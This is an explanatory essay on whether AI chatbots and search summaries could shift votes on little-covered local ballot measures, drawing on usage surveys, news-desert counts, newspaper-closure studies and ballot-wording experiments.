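# AI-written explainers and local civic debate

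## AI explainers and local ballot questions: the background

A ballot measure is a proposed law, tax, bond or charter change that voters approve or reject directly. American states, counties, cities and school districts put such measures to a vote. An AI explainer is a text that a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) writes to tell readers what a public question is about. Some Americans read one before voting in the 2026 midterm elections. It is hard to say whether these texts could shift opinion on a local question, partly because researchers have mostly studied candidates or statewide votes.

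Statewide ballot measures get attention. California voters had 14 of them to research in 2026, and for Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026), correspondent David Brancaccio tried three chatbots on his own California ballot. A county library tax, by contrast, is usually a low-salience question, meaning one that gets little attention, so most voters come to it with few facts and no settled opinion.

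### What local voters decide

Many local ballot measures are requests for money. A levy is a property tax for a stated purpose, such as fire engines or a library. Its rate is usually an amount per $1,000 of assessed value, the value the local assessor gives a property for tax purposes, which can be well below the market price. A bond measure lets voters decide whether a government can borrow a fixed sum, typically to build something, and repay it over many years. The headline sum is normally the amount borrowed, excluding interest.

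Other measures change rules. A change to a charter, the basic law of a city or county, might lengthen council terms or move powers from an elected mayor to an appointed manager. In a zoning referendum, voters keep or overturn a council's decision about what owners may build on a piece of land. A simple majority decides many of these questions, though some states require a larger majority for certain taxes and bonds.

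In an invented example, a county asks its voters for a six-year library levy of $0.25 per $1,000 of assessed value. The owner of a $300,000 home would pay 300 × $0.25, or $75 a year. The county has $2 billion of taxable property, so the levy would raise $500,000 a year. It needs a simple majority to pass. If 8,000 people vote and it passes by 51% to 49%, the margin is 160 votes. If 80 of the Yes voters had chosen No, the vote would have tied at 4,000 each and the levy would have failed.

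Those figures leave out much that a voter might want to know, such as whether the levy replaces an older one or adds to it, and what the library would cut without the money. Somebody has to read the county's resolution and the library's budget to find out, or ask.

### Where voters have learned about them

The ballot title, the short official wording of a measure on the ballot, is the only text about the measure that every voter sees. In many places, lawyers for the government that proposed the measure write the title, and that government usually wants the measure to pass.

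Some voters also get an official voter guide, a government publication that describes the measures on a ballot, often with arguments from both sides. California, Oregon and Washington send guides to households. Elsewhere, a resident may find only a sample ballot and a legal notice. People with limited political knowledge, who have the most to gain from a guide, are the least likely to use one, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*.

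A local newspaper reporter who had sat through the budget meetings could once tell readers whether the library was really short of money, and the editorial page might recommend a vote. Many communities no longer have that reporter. Campaigns supply mailers and yard signs, but a small levy may have a committee of library supporters on one side and nobody on the other. Neighbours are another source of information.

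Most voters still expect to learn about candidates from older sources. For *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the newsletter caucusai and the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters in May 2026 how they were likely to learn about candidates. News articles came first at 68%, followed by conversations with friends, family or colleagues (62%), Google Search (62%), candidates' websites (57%) and social media (53%). Only 15% expected to use a chatbot. This ranking probably does not carry over to a library levy, which has no candidate's website and may have no news article about it. That leaves friends and search, and a search now often leads to an AI explainer.

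### Four kinds of AI explainer

The most familiar kind of AI explainer is the chatbot answer. A reader asks about a local levy in her own words and can follow up, so two neighbours may get quite different explanations.

A search summary is the AI-written passage that a search engine puts above its list of links. States United, an organisation that works on elections, points out in *AI and Elections* (2026) that voters see these summaries without choosing to open a chatbot. Search engines can also stop showing them. States United was asking Google common voter questions in early 2026 when, around 2 February, Google began to replace many of the summaries with lists of links. The average answer had been about 225 words long, but the new ones had only nine words of text, plus the links.

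An AI voter guide is a tool built for a particular election, usually around chosen documents. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that gave Californians official information in the November 2024 election, and studied its use on three citizen-initiated measures. The last kind, the AI-written local article, looks like ordinary news. A publisher feeds a model the agenda, minutes or recording of a public meeting and posts the resulting story, with or without an editor's check. Readers all see the same text and may not know that a model wrote it.

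### How a chatbot answers a ballot question

Suppose a resident of the invented county types: "What would the library levy do?"

The model's ability to write an explainer comes mostly from training, which happened long beforehand. The company trained it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then adjusted it with examples and ratings of good answers. The model learns from this what levies are and how people tend to write about libraries and taxes. It probably learns nothing about this levy, because the county may have put it on the ballot after the company gathered the training text.

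The product then inserts a system prompt before the resident's question. She does not see this text, which contains the company's instructions for how the model should behave, for instance on political topics. The product may also add her location or details from earlier chats. These additions make outside testing harder. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on election questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, collecting most answers through the channels that software developers use. They warn that these channels may not have the same system prompts, filters and election safeguards as the apps voters open.

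In retrieval, an AI system fetches documents and writes its answer from them instead of relying on training alone. The system turns the question into search queries, picks some of the pages that come back and gives the model passages from them. It might find dozens of news stories and an official analysis for a statewide proposition, but for the levy it might find the county's legal notice, the library's own appeal for support and a page about some other county's library. Retrieval also does not keep an answer fully up to date. States United found that the platforms' lists of candidates were often incomplete while filings were still coming in, and attributed this to old training data and only periodic retrieval.

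Last, the model drafts the answer, one small piece of text at a time. Each piece depends on the instructions, the question, the fetched passages and the answer so far. The choice of each piece is partly random, so the same question can produce materially different answers on different runs. Because De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt only once, they caution against reading small gaps between models as exact. When the fetched passages lack a fact, the model can fill the gap with general patterns from its training. If the county's notice does not explain what the $500,000 a year is for, the answer may still contain a fluent sentence about longer opening hours and children's programmes, because library levies usually fund those things.

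Search engines produce summaries in much the same way, but without the conversation. The builder of an AI voter guide limits retrieval to chosen documents instead of the open web.

### Who uses them

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*, published in June 2026. It found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (on a slightly different question), and that 24% used one daily.

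Pew Research Center's published table for this survey shows that 42% of all US adults search for information with chatbots, which is roughly 86% of those who use chatbots. States United also reports the figure as about four in ten adults. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) misreports it as about 42% of chatbot users, which would mean that only about 21% of adults search this way, half the actual share.

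News is a less common use of chatbots, at 13% in the February survey, though de la Fuente and colleagues, who link to the same study, write "approximately 10 percent". By August, 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to Haner (2026), *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did.

Search summaries reach many more people. In February, 60% of adults read them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in August 77% came across them at least sometimes, and 59% did so often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. These figures cover searches on all topics. Google has switched to showing only links for some election queries, so people who often see summaries may still get none when they look up a ballot question.

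The best figure for elections comes from a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, three weeks before the midterms. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% used chatbots for this purpose. The news site Fingerlakes1.com broke the result down in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of the 427 respondents who did so, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% were checking claims they had come across elsewhere and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. The listed purposes do not include ballot measures. Among adults under 50, 11% used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and over.

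Other polls give higher numbers, mostly because their questions are looser. The 15% in the caucusai poll is about what voters expected to do six months later. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and the other 44% sometimes did. But that question was about people's reasons for using chatbots, with "never" as one of the options, and it covered politics in general. The October figure is safer to use for an actual election.

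If 8% of the library levy's 8,000 voters asked a chatbot about anything to do with the election, that would be 640 people. If all the voters were over 50, it would be 320, and local electorates do tend to be older than the adult population. Both numbers are well above the 80 switched votes that would sink the levy in a 51–49 race. However, only some of these people would ask about the levy, and fewer still would change their vote because of the answer. Search summaries could add many readers, though nobody can say how many without knowing how many residents look the levy up.

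In the caucusai poll, voters who were undecided about Congress were less likely to plan on using a chatbot (9%) than those who had picked a party (15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters). They were also less likely to plan on using any of the other sources. But being undecided about Congress is different from being undecided about a library levy, since a committed partisan can easily have no view on the levy.

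Trust in AI-generated information is low. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 people taken in July and August, found that only 9% of adults were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% had little or no confidence in it. But 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand. Distrust helps most when people have something to check the answer against. Only 20% thought AI-generated information was easy to verify, and a one-page legal notice will not make that much easier.

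### Voters who asked

Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat, had dozens of local contests on her Los Angeles County ballot. She photographed it and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Claude made no recommendation at first. After she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, it gave her voter guides, a description of each race and a suggested vote for mayor.

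Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, starting from a list of every race. When he asked about immigration in the US Senate race, ChatGPT said that less detailed material was publicly available for one candidate, so it would not assign her generic party positions. Several other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for down-ballot races with less news coverage, where such gaps are likely to be wider than in a Senate race.

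David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, got around the gap before a school board election by uploading an hour-long video of a campaign forum to an AI tool and asking which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely agreed with its picks. Most people will not look for the video, though, and Rand warned that the tools tend to mirror the user's biases. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, asked in the same report what the alternative is, since few voters will spend hours in the county clerk's office. A voter who would otherwise guess from the ballot title may well do better with an imperfect explainer.

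All three were choosing among people, and each gave a criterion for the choice: a party leaning, a set of beliefs or some values. A resident who asks what the library levy would do gives no criterion, so the model has to select the main issue, whether that is the $75, the library's opening hours or the county's debts.

### The argument

A shift in opinion is not harm in itself. Someone who learns from an explainer that the levy would cost her $75 a year, when she had feared $750, has good reason to change her vote. The worry is about shifts that come from mistakes or from a lean that readers cannot see, and it rests on five premises:

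1. Many local ballot questions get little or no independent reporting, so residents have few other places to look.
2. Voters who know little about a question and have no firm opinion on it are easier to move, whether by its wording or by new information.
3. Enough of these voters read an AI explainer to matter in a close vote.
4. AI explainers contain errors, and even an accurate one can lean to one side through what it includes and how it puts things.
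5. Many residents read the same answer, or answers built from the same few documents, so the errors and leans push in one direction instead of cancelling out.
6. Therefore, AI explainers could shift local opinion for bad reasons, and in a close vote they could change the result.

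## What happens when local news coverage disappears

The argument's first premise is that many local ballot questions get little or no independent reporting. People who make this case usually cite a map of US counties with no local news outlet. The map is worrying, but its makers set out to count outlets, not to measure coverage of particular ballot questions. A voter deciding on a library levy needs one decent story about it.

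### What a news desert is

Northwestern University's Medill journalism school runs the main American count of news deserts. In the Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), project director Zach Metzger describes these as counties without any source of professional, locally based news. A TV station two counties away does not count because it isn't locally based, even if everyone in the county watches it, and a neighbourhood Facebook group does not count because it isn't professional.

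Metzger explained in *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) that the researchers look through several editions of a newspaper, where they can, to see whether it covers public meetings such as those of the school board before counting it as a source. They exclude advertising papers, community newsletters, business journals and anything published only monthly or every two weeks. They also exclude content farms that publish AI-generated text, so an automated site cannot take a county off the list. Patch, a network with more than 11,000 local sites, was too big to check by hand, so the team wrote a program to pull the ten latest stories from each site. They counted a site as active if at least two of those stories were original reporting from the past month. The 2025 database has 535 Patch sites.

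A county can have poor coverage without being a news desert. In 2025, 1,525 of the 3,144 US counties had exactly one news source, typically a weekly newspaper. Metzger's figure of almost 50 million Americans with limited or no access to local news includes people in these counties as well as in those with no source. But having one source is very different from having none when voters face a ballot question. A good weekly can explain a library levy well, although no rival reporter will catch its mistakes.

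Some newspapers survive without any reporters, and the Medill Local News Initiative calls these "ghost papers". Looking through recent editions should identify the worst of them, but a paper that prints the council's press releases can look a lot like one that reports on it.

Some local questions go uncovered even in a city with many news outlets. In the Medill Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026), Terry Heifetz, who produced TV news in Indianapolis around 2000, recalls four viable TV newsrooms, two print newsrooms and a couple of good radio stations. Mergers and cuts have since shrunk that market. But even a healthy market has more school boards and library districts than reporters, and newsrooms can easily end up covering a murder trial instead of a small suburb's bond measure. That leaves the suburb's voters in much the same position as people in a news desert, though Indianapolis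 is far from being one.

### The 2026 figures

By October 2026, 238 counties, or about one in thirteen, were news deserts. That was 26 more than a year earlier, which Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026) describes as the largest one-year rise in at least five years. The previous year's rise was six.

The 2025 baseline is 213 counties in the web introduction to that year's edition, on the Medill Local News Initiative site, but 212 in the full report. The rise of 26 is measured from 212. Medill seems to have removed one county from the list after posting the introduction, though it is unclear why. Measured from 213, the rise would be 25, still far larger than the previous year's.

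The 2026 edition also covers commercial TV stations for the first time. Counting a new kind of outlet can only remove counties from the list, so this change does not explain the jump.

Newspaper closures are the obvious cause of lost local coverage. According to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), 170 papers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, or nearly three a week. That may not be much faster than before. Metzger's 2025 report counted 148 papers lost in a year, including mergers, which is also nearly three a week, although the report gives the rate as "a little more than two". Where papers close probably matters more, because almost half of all counties are down to one source and a closure has a good chance of removing the last one.

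Illinois lost 30 of the 170 papers, twice as many as Iowa, which lost the next most. One company, Paddock Publications, closed more than a dozen in June. Five counties in southern Illinois, a 130-mile stretch from Alexander to Edwards, now have essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional paper, the Southern Illinoisan in Marion, has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, said nobody routinely gets to places like Alexander County. In October, the Illinois Press Foundation and Southern Illinois University launched a nonprofit news service for the region with a $100,000 grant, which might pay one or two full-time reporters for a year.

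### What counting by county misses

Massachusetts has no news-desert county. But What Works, a site about local journalism, complained in *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) that the state's counties barely govern. Its 351 cities and towns handle local government, each with its own council or select board and its own school committee. A small town may have a strong news outlet while the town next door has none. Each town can also put its own tax question to voters, so a county map is too coarse to show which voters get news coverage of the question they face.

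Cities and suburbs have lost the most papers. Metzger found that almost 70% of the roughly 3,500 newspapers that have vanished since 2005 were in predominantly urban counties. Columbus, Ohio, lost more than 45 papers, or 74% of its total. Columbus is still not a news desert, but a suburb that lost its own weekly may have no reporter at its council meetings.

Counting journalists measures the problem better than counting outlets. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) puts the national average at the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. About 70% of counties fall below that average. If the invented county with the library levy has 20,000 residents, the national average would give it about one and a half journalists to cover the county board, the schools, the courts, high school sports and the election. Whether they reported on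 the levy would depend on what else happened that month.

The count also errs in the other direction by leaving out sources that reach residents. According to Metzger, public radio signals reach 82% of news deserts if repeater stations are included, although repeaters only rebroadcast programmes from elsewhere. Gordon Borrell of Borrell Associates, which analyses local advertising, objected in a reader comment under MediaPost's *Starved For News* that Medill ignores commercial radio stations with working journalists. His examples were a news website that covers Dunn County, North Dakota, and a rural radio network that serves a dozen supposed news deserts in Nebraska. He added that football and Eagle Scout awards are sometimes the only news in a town of 4,000. That may be true in most weeks, but a tax vote would also be news there.

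The list of 238 counties includes some places where residents can still get local news and omits many where they can't get any news about their own town. The omissions are probably the larger error for ballot questions, because most news deserts are thinly populated and most Americans live in metropolitan areas. A better test of the premise would count the independent stories about each measure in a sample of local measures. No national count of that kind seems to exist.

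### Does lost coverage change anything?

News deserts differ from the rest of the country in many ways besides news coverage. In Metzger's 2025 figures, their median household income was $61,595, against $77,719 nationally, and 20.5% of residents had at least a bachelor's degree, against 36.2%. Elections there might draw little interest, and voters might be poorly informed, even with a newspaper. A local economic slump can also hurt both the newspaper and civic participation. When a large employer leaves, the paper loses advertisers and the county loses some of its most active residents. To attribute any change to lost coverage, researchers have to separate its effects from those of the slump.

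In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that local governments' borrowing costs on bonds rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a newspaper closed. They estimate the added cost at about $650,000 per bond issue, but that total reflects large loans. A town that borrowed $10 million would pay $5,000 to $11,000 more a year at first. They explain the increase by arguing that lenders charge more when nobody is watching the government. They also found higher government wages and larger deficits after closures.

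To rule out a local economic slump as the cause, they compared counties that lost a paper with neighbouring counties that did not, since neighbours tend to share an economy. They also used the spread of Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, which took revenue from newspapers regardless of the state of the local government's finances. Neighbours can still differ in ways that hurt both a newspaper and a county's credit, and Craigslist reached big cities first. The evidence is still fairly convincing, because it's hard to think of one hidden cause that would bias both comparisons.

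In *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog* (2020), Meghan Rubado and Jay Jennings matched staffing at 11 California newspapers with mayoral races in 46 cities over 20 years. Where newsrooms shrank sharply, the races became less competitive, and there was weaker evidence of lower turnout. Because a newspaper often covers several cities, trouble in one small city is unlikely to have caused the cuts. But the result is suggestive, since a regional recession could still hit the newspaper and all its cities together, and 11 newspapers is a small sample.

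The cleanest design is in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), where James Snyder and David Strömberg used the poor fit between newspaper markets and congressional districts rather than newspaper closures. They measured this fit, which they called "congruence", by multiplying each paper's share of a county's newspaper sales by the share of its readers who live in the congressional district, then adding up the results. If one paper has 60% of the county's sales and half of its readers live in the district, while another has 40% of sales and a tenth of its readers there, congruence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. A figure near 1 means that the local papers have good commercial reasons to write about the district's representative.

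Where newspaper markets matched congressional districts poorly, newspapers ran fewer stories about the representative, and voters were less likely to recall the representative's name or have an opinion of them. These representatives testified at fewer congressional hearings and broke with their party less often, and their areas received less federal money. Moving a district line doesn't make a county poorer, so local decline is a poor explanation for these results. Some doubt remains because politicians draw the lines and may keep some close-knit communities whole and split others.

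The same mechanism should apply to a town vote. Even a thriving regional paper with readers in forty towns has little reason to assign a reporter for a day to one town's levy.

In *The Decline of Local News and Its Effects* (2018), Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless analysed more than 10,000 newspaper stories about US House campaigns in 2010 and 2014, and combined them with a survey that interviewed the same people in both years. People whose local coverage shrank knew less about their House race four years later and took less part in it. Comparing people with their earlier selves accounts for traits that stayed the same, such as their schooling, but not for changes in the race. A race that becomes one-sided gets fewer stories and also interests voters less. Hayes and Lawless adjusted for competitiveness, but no such adjustment is perfect.

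Closures may also make voting more partisan. Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway, in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (2018), compared 66 places that had lost a newspaper with 77 similar ones that had not. Split-ticket voting, in which someone picks different parties for president and senator, was 1.9 percentage points lower where the paper had closed. They matched places on a list of characteristics to separate the effect of closures from that of local decline, but places that were already becoming more partisan for a reason not on the list could produce the same gap.

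*Home Style Opinion* (2021), by the same three authors, examines the Desert Sun, a newspaper in Palm Springs, California, which dropped national politics from its opinion page for July 2019. Polarisation slowed among some groups of residents, compared with another Californian city whose paper made no such change. The local economy had no time to change in a month, so this is better evidence that a newspaper's content matters, though it comes from a single city.

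Most of these studies leave room for doubt on their own, but the doubts differ from study to study. A hidden economic slump might explain the bond prices, for example, but it can't explain why voters know less where newspaper markets and congressional districts overlap poorly. So it seems safe to conclude that when local coverage disappears, voters know less and officials face less scrutiny.

None of the studies measured votes on ballot measures, so applying their findings to a library levy is an extrapolation. Losing local coverage may well matter more for a levy than for a House race. A voter who knows nothing else about a House candidate can use the party label on the ballot, but a levy normally has no label. But a levy is also simpler to understand than a member of Congress, and a clear ballot title that includes the tax rate could replace a good part of a news story.

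### Where residents turn instead

The Reuters Institute at Oxford says that local media once had a near-monopoly on some kinds of local information, and that people can now choose from a range of other sources. Medill asked residents of news deserts which ones they use, in a survey of 1,000 people that the polling firm Qualtrics ran between 22 July and 8 August 2025. Half of the respondents lived in news deserts and half in counties with plenty of news outlets.

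These were the main sources in news deserts, as MediaPost lists them:

| Source of local news | Share of news-desert respondents |
|---|---|
| Groups or pages on social media | 42% |
| Local television | 41% |
| Search engines | 35% |
| Relatives and friends | 33% |
| Influencers on social media | 30% |
| Local radio, or podcasts about local news | 25% |
| Local news sites that exist only online | 23% |

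Medill's headline finding was that 51% of people in news deserts who follow the news daily get local news from non-journalistic sources. Its write-up, which beSpacific reposted in *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*, concludes that slightly more of them relied on such sources than on news organisations. The survey can't support that comparison, because with 500 respondents the margin of error is more than four percentage points either way, which makes 51% indistinguishable from half. Local TV is also as common a source as social media groups, even in counties classed as news deserts. Many of those stations presumably broadcast from a city some distance away and are unlikely to send a camera crew to a library board meeting.

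Other differences between the two groups were too large to be chance. In news deserts, 46% trusted local news, against 59% in the well-served counties. In the past five years, 9% had spoken to a journalist or given an interview, against 22%, and 20% had acted on a community issue because of a news story, against 34%. But Medill compared some of the poorest and most rural counties with some of the best-served ones, so income and education could account for much of the difference.

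Residents often see no gap in their local news. Briefly's *Many people who live in "local news deserts" don't feel deprived*, which summarises a Nieman Lab article on the survey, reports that people in news deserts follow the news at nearly the same rate as others and seem satisfied with what they find. Jessica Collier, who led an earlier project at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly explained in Marketplace's *Not everyone who lives in a news desert would describe it* (2024) that people in news deserts don't always believe they live in one. This complicates the idea that residents look for a replacement, since people who feel well informed have no reason to, at least until they find an unfamiliar question on their ballot.

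### Do AI explainers fill the gap?

There is little direct evidence that voters turn to AI explainers when their local newspaper closes. The idea is plausible, because voters still have questions and a chatbot will answer any of them at once.

MediaPost's list of sources from the Medill survey does not include AI. The closest category is search engines, at 35%. Most adults now come across AI summaries when they search, so some of those residents have probably read an AI explainer without choosing to, though it is unknown how many did so on a local question. Some of the voters NPR interviewed used chatbots for down-ballot races because they found little coverage. A handful of interviews can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more where a newspaper has closed.

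People in news deserts may use AI less than people elsewhere. Their median age is 43.5, compared with 39.2 nationally, and older adults are less likely to ask chatbots about elections. On average, fewer than half of residents in these counties can get the fastest wired internet, though a text answer needs little bandwidth. Not everyone sees chatbots as a substitute for a newspaper, either. In a national survey of adults and teenagers described by the American Press Institute, 41% said local news was best at giving people useful information, a larger share than chose national news, influencers or AI chatbots.

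In *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*, Greene, Pisharody and Shapiro compared what millions of Microsoft Edge users read inside and outside news deserts. They found little evidence that residents of news deserts visited more low-quality sites, or that search engines and social media sent them to such sites more often. They found some evidence that residents read more national news. This fits the polarisation studies and suggests that nothing may replace the missing local stories. But records of site visits reveal little about the AI summaries people read on the search page itself.

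AI summaries may also be helping to create the gap in local coverage that they might later fill, by taking readers and revenue from newspapers. Metzger reported that monthly page views at 100 of the largest newspapers fell by more than 45% in four years, and linked the fall partly to search engines that show a summary, so that readers never reach the article. Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) gives a 50% drop in traffic to local newspapers' websites. The effect of AI summaries is hard to measure, because print advertising was collapsing long before they existed and the price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in the past year.

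An AI explainer with a given error rate could do more damage in a news desert than in a well-covered town, even if people in both places use AI equally often. A voter in the well-covered town who gets a wrong answer about the levy may still see the right figure in the newspaper, or hear it from a neighbour who did. In a town without coverage, she and her neighbour are both less likely to find it. For the same reason, a good explainer could do more good there.

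Researchers could test the stronger claim that AI explainers replace newspapers by comparing counties that became news deserts in 2026 with similar counties nearby that still have an outlet. If the claim is true, chatbot questions about county boards and school levies should have risen faster after the closures in the counties that lost their outlets. AI companies and search engines have the records needed to check this.

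## Why little-known ballot questions are sensitive to wording and information

The argument's second premise is that voters are easier to sway when they know little about a question and have no firm opinion on it. But one of the best-known studies of ballot measures found that people can know very little and still vote much as they would if they knew a lot.

### How poorly informed voters can vote well

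California's 1988 ballot had five long, technical initiatives on insurance reform. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed people who had voted on them. Those who could not answer detailed questions about the initiatives, but knew which side the insurance industry was on, voted much like those who could answer them.

The insurance industry's position was a cue, a single fact that can substitute for many others. Insurers know what a law would cost them, and voters know that insurers want to avoid that cost. A driver who wants cheaper insurance can therefore vote against whatever the insurers support without reading the measure. If most voters have a cue like this, a slanted ballot title or a mistaken explainer should have little effect on them.

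Cues don't always work, though. In a model from Lupia's dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, voters choose between the status quo and a proposed alternative. When they lack information, the result matches the wishes of a fully informed majority only under certain conditions.

In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins studied California's Proposition 7 of 2008, which would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Student volunteers interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters leaving the polls. They first asked voters whether they favoured much more renewable power even if it meant higher bills, and about eight minutes later asked how they had voted on Proposition 7. In between and afterwards, they asked three factual questions: what the renewable target was, whether the measure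 limited bill increases, and which side the power companies took. Only 2.4% of the voters got all three right.

As Lupia would predict, voters who knew that the power companies opposed the measure voted in line with their stated preference as reliably as voters who knew the facts. But voters who knew neither did just as well, so knowledge made no measurable difference. Overall, 26.4% voted against their stated preference.

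One reading is that voters need even less than Lupia thought, because a general view on renewable energy and a glance at the ballot title are enough. That would make the title more important, since it may be all that some voters have. The campaigns also spent almost $40 million between them, so many "uninformed" voters had probably picked up an impression from advertisements they could no longer recall. The sample was also unusually well educated, with 72% of those over 25 holding a college degree, compared with 35% in the city as a whole. The results are therefore weak evidence about voters in a county where nobody has bought an advertisement.

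### What a library levy lacks

Ballot measures such as levies have no party label, and they also lack the other cues that ballots give about candidates. Candidates' names often suggest gender and ethnicity, and some states list their occupations. Statewide campaigns make up for this with endorsements. Burnett and colleagues explain that, to be useful, an endorsement must come from someone who knows the subject and whom voters have some reason to believe, such as a penalty for lying, a way to check, or evidence of how much the endorser is willing to spend. The power companies spent almost $30 million to defeat Proposition 7, which left little doubt that their opposition was sincere.

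The invented county's library levy would cost the owner of a $300,000 home $75 a year, and no industry stands to lose from it. A committee of library supporters favours it, but voters learn little from that because the committee would support almost any library levy. They also learn little from a taxpayers' group that opposes every tax. A useful cue would come from someone who supports some proposals and opposes others, such as a newspaper's editorial board or a county commissioner known for being careful with money. But many counties no longer have a newspaper editorial board, and few residents could name a commissioner with that reputation.

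Voters still have some cues. The ballot title presumably contains the words "library" and "tax", and many voters will decide on one of those words alone. A trusted neighbour who follows the county board is as good a cue as any insurance company's position. But a voter who has no such neighbour and no fixed view on libraries or taxes has very little to base a decision on.

### Attention, importance, knowledge and opinion

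Low-salience ballot questions can still be important, and voters seem to recognise this even when they have never heard of the questions. In *Predicting Vote Choice and Election Outcomes from Ballot Wording*, Shulman, Sweitzer and colleagues (2022) define a measure as low-salience if nobody spends money campaigning on it, it doesn't raise a social or moral issue, and it has no obvious partisan side. By that test, 30.5% of the 167 statewide measures of 2018 had low salience, and they expect the share to be much higher among local bonds and sales taxes. When they showed 40 low-salience measures to a group of Ohio voters, the average rating was 2.30 for familiarity and 3.60 for importance, apparently on the same scale.

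Knowing little about a ballot question is also different from having a weak opinion on it. A retired accountant who votes against every property tax may know nothing about the library levy, but an explainer is unlikely to change her vote. Her neighbour may have read the county's whole budget and still be undecided, which probably makes him easier to persuade.

Shulman and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael (2017) in which simple wording won more support than complex wording among people with no prior view of a policy. Among people who already had a view, the simple version made supporters more favourable and opponents less so. Clearer text helped these people see whether the policy matched what they wanted, but for people without a view it seems to have acted more like a recommendation.

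Wording and information are most likely to sway voters who have a weak opinion and no good cue about how to vote. Knowing little about a question makes both conditions more likely but doesn't guarantee either. Many voters on a local levy probably fit this description, although nobody seems to have counted them.

### What happens when the words change

Researchers usually test wording by randomly assigning people to see different versions of the same measure, often on subjects people feel strongly about. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which Hastings and Cann asked people to vote on same-sex marriage under one of two titles. About 39% voted for the measure when it was called "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", compared with slightly more than 50% when it was called "Protect Marriage".

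In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues varied the wording of five policies on minority rights to bring out people's preference for the status quo. This changed the Yes vote by 5 to 8 percentage points, with the largest shift among the least informed people. The study is the most direct evidence that little-known ballot questions are sensitive to wording, though even poorly informed people will have had some feelings about minority rights.

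Wording doesn't always have a large effect. In *Voter experience and ballot language framing effects*, Rossier (2021) showed two ballot questions to people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Changing the wording drastically cut support for one question, but the results for the other were inconclusive.

Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan studied when the wording of a ballot measure affects how people vote. In their online experiment in the summer of 2010, about 6,100 Americans voted on two measures. One would have banned same-sex marriage, and the other would have lifted a ban on public funding for abortions. Each person saw one of two descriptions of each measure, and some also saw which prominent interest groups supported and opposed it. The description changed how people voted, but it had far less effect on those who had seen the endorsements. Burnett later told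 The Daily Signal, in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, that he and Kogan chose these issues because people's views on them should have been hard to change.

This result matters most where there is no campaign and no press coverage. In a statewide race, the ballot title is one of dozens of messages, and voters have usually heard who is for and against the measure before they read it. A voter on the library levy is closer to the people in the experiment who saw only the description. Her opinion is probably weaker than theirs, so the wording could sway her more. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment's endorsements came from well-known groups, and learning that the Friends of the Library support a levy would presumably do less to offset a slanted title.

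An AI explainer could strengthen or weaken the influence of a ballot question's title. If it mostly repeats the title that the county's lawyers wrote, voters see the county's wording a second time. If it reports the cost, the alternatives and who opposes the levy, it helps voters decide as endorsements do, and the title matters less. The same chatbot could mostly repeat the title for a levy with one source but provide this fuller information for a proposition with fifty.

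Voters misled by a bad summary are unlikely to correct the mistake by reading the full measure. In a follow-up experiment, Burnett and Kogan put a highlighted link to the full text directly below the summary, and only 6% of people clicked it. People might be more diligent when their own taxes are at stake, but a county resolution is also less interesting than a question about abortion.

None of this proves that wording has decided a real election. Burnett says nobody can know that for certain, because the same election can't be run twice, but that it would be safe to infer that the language matters if the result is close. That inference seems a little hasty, because a close result shows only that a small effect would have been enough to change the outcome, not that there was one.

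### Questions about waste fees and school roofs

Two experiments from 2012 and 2013 used questions much closer to a library levy. One question presented a hypothetical proposal to raise the waste collection fee in Leon County, Florida, by $1.75 a month, to $10.75. It was adapted from a real measure in Kearney, Missouri. One version gave the amount and who would pay. The other also included what the money was for, which was running, maintaining and equipping the waste system.

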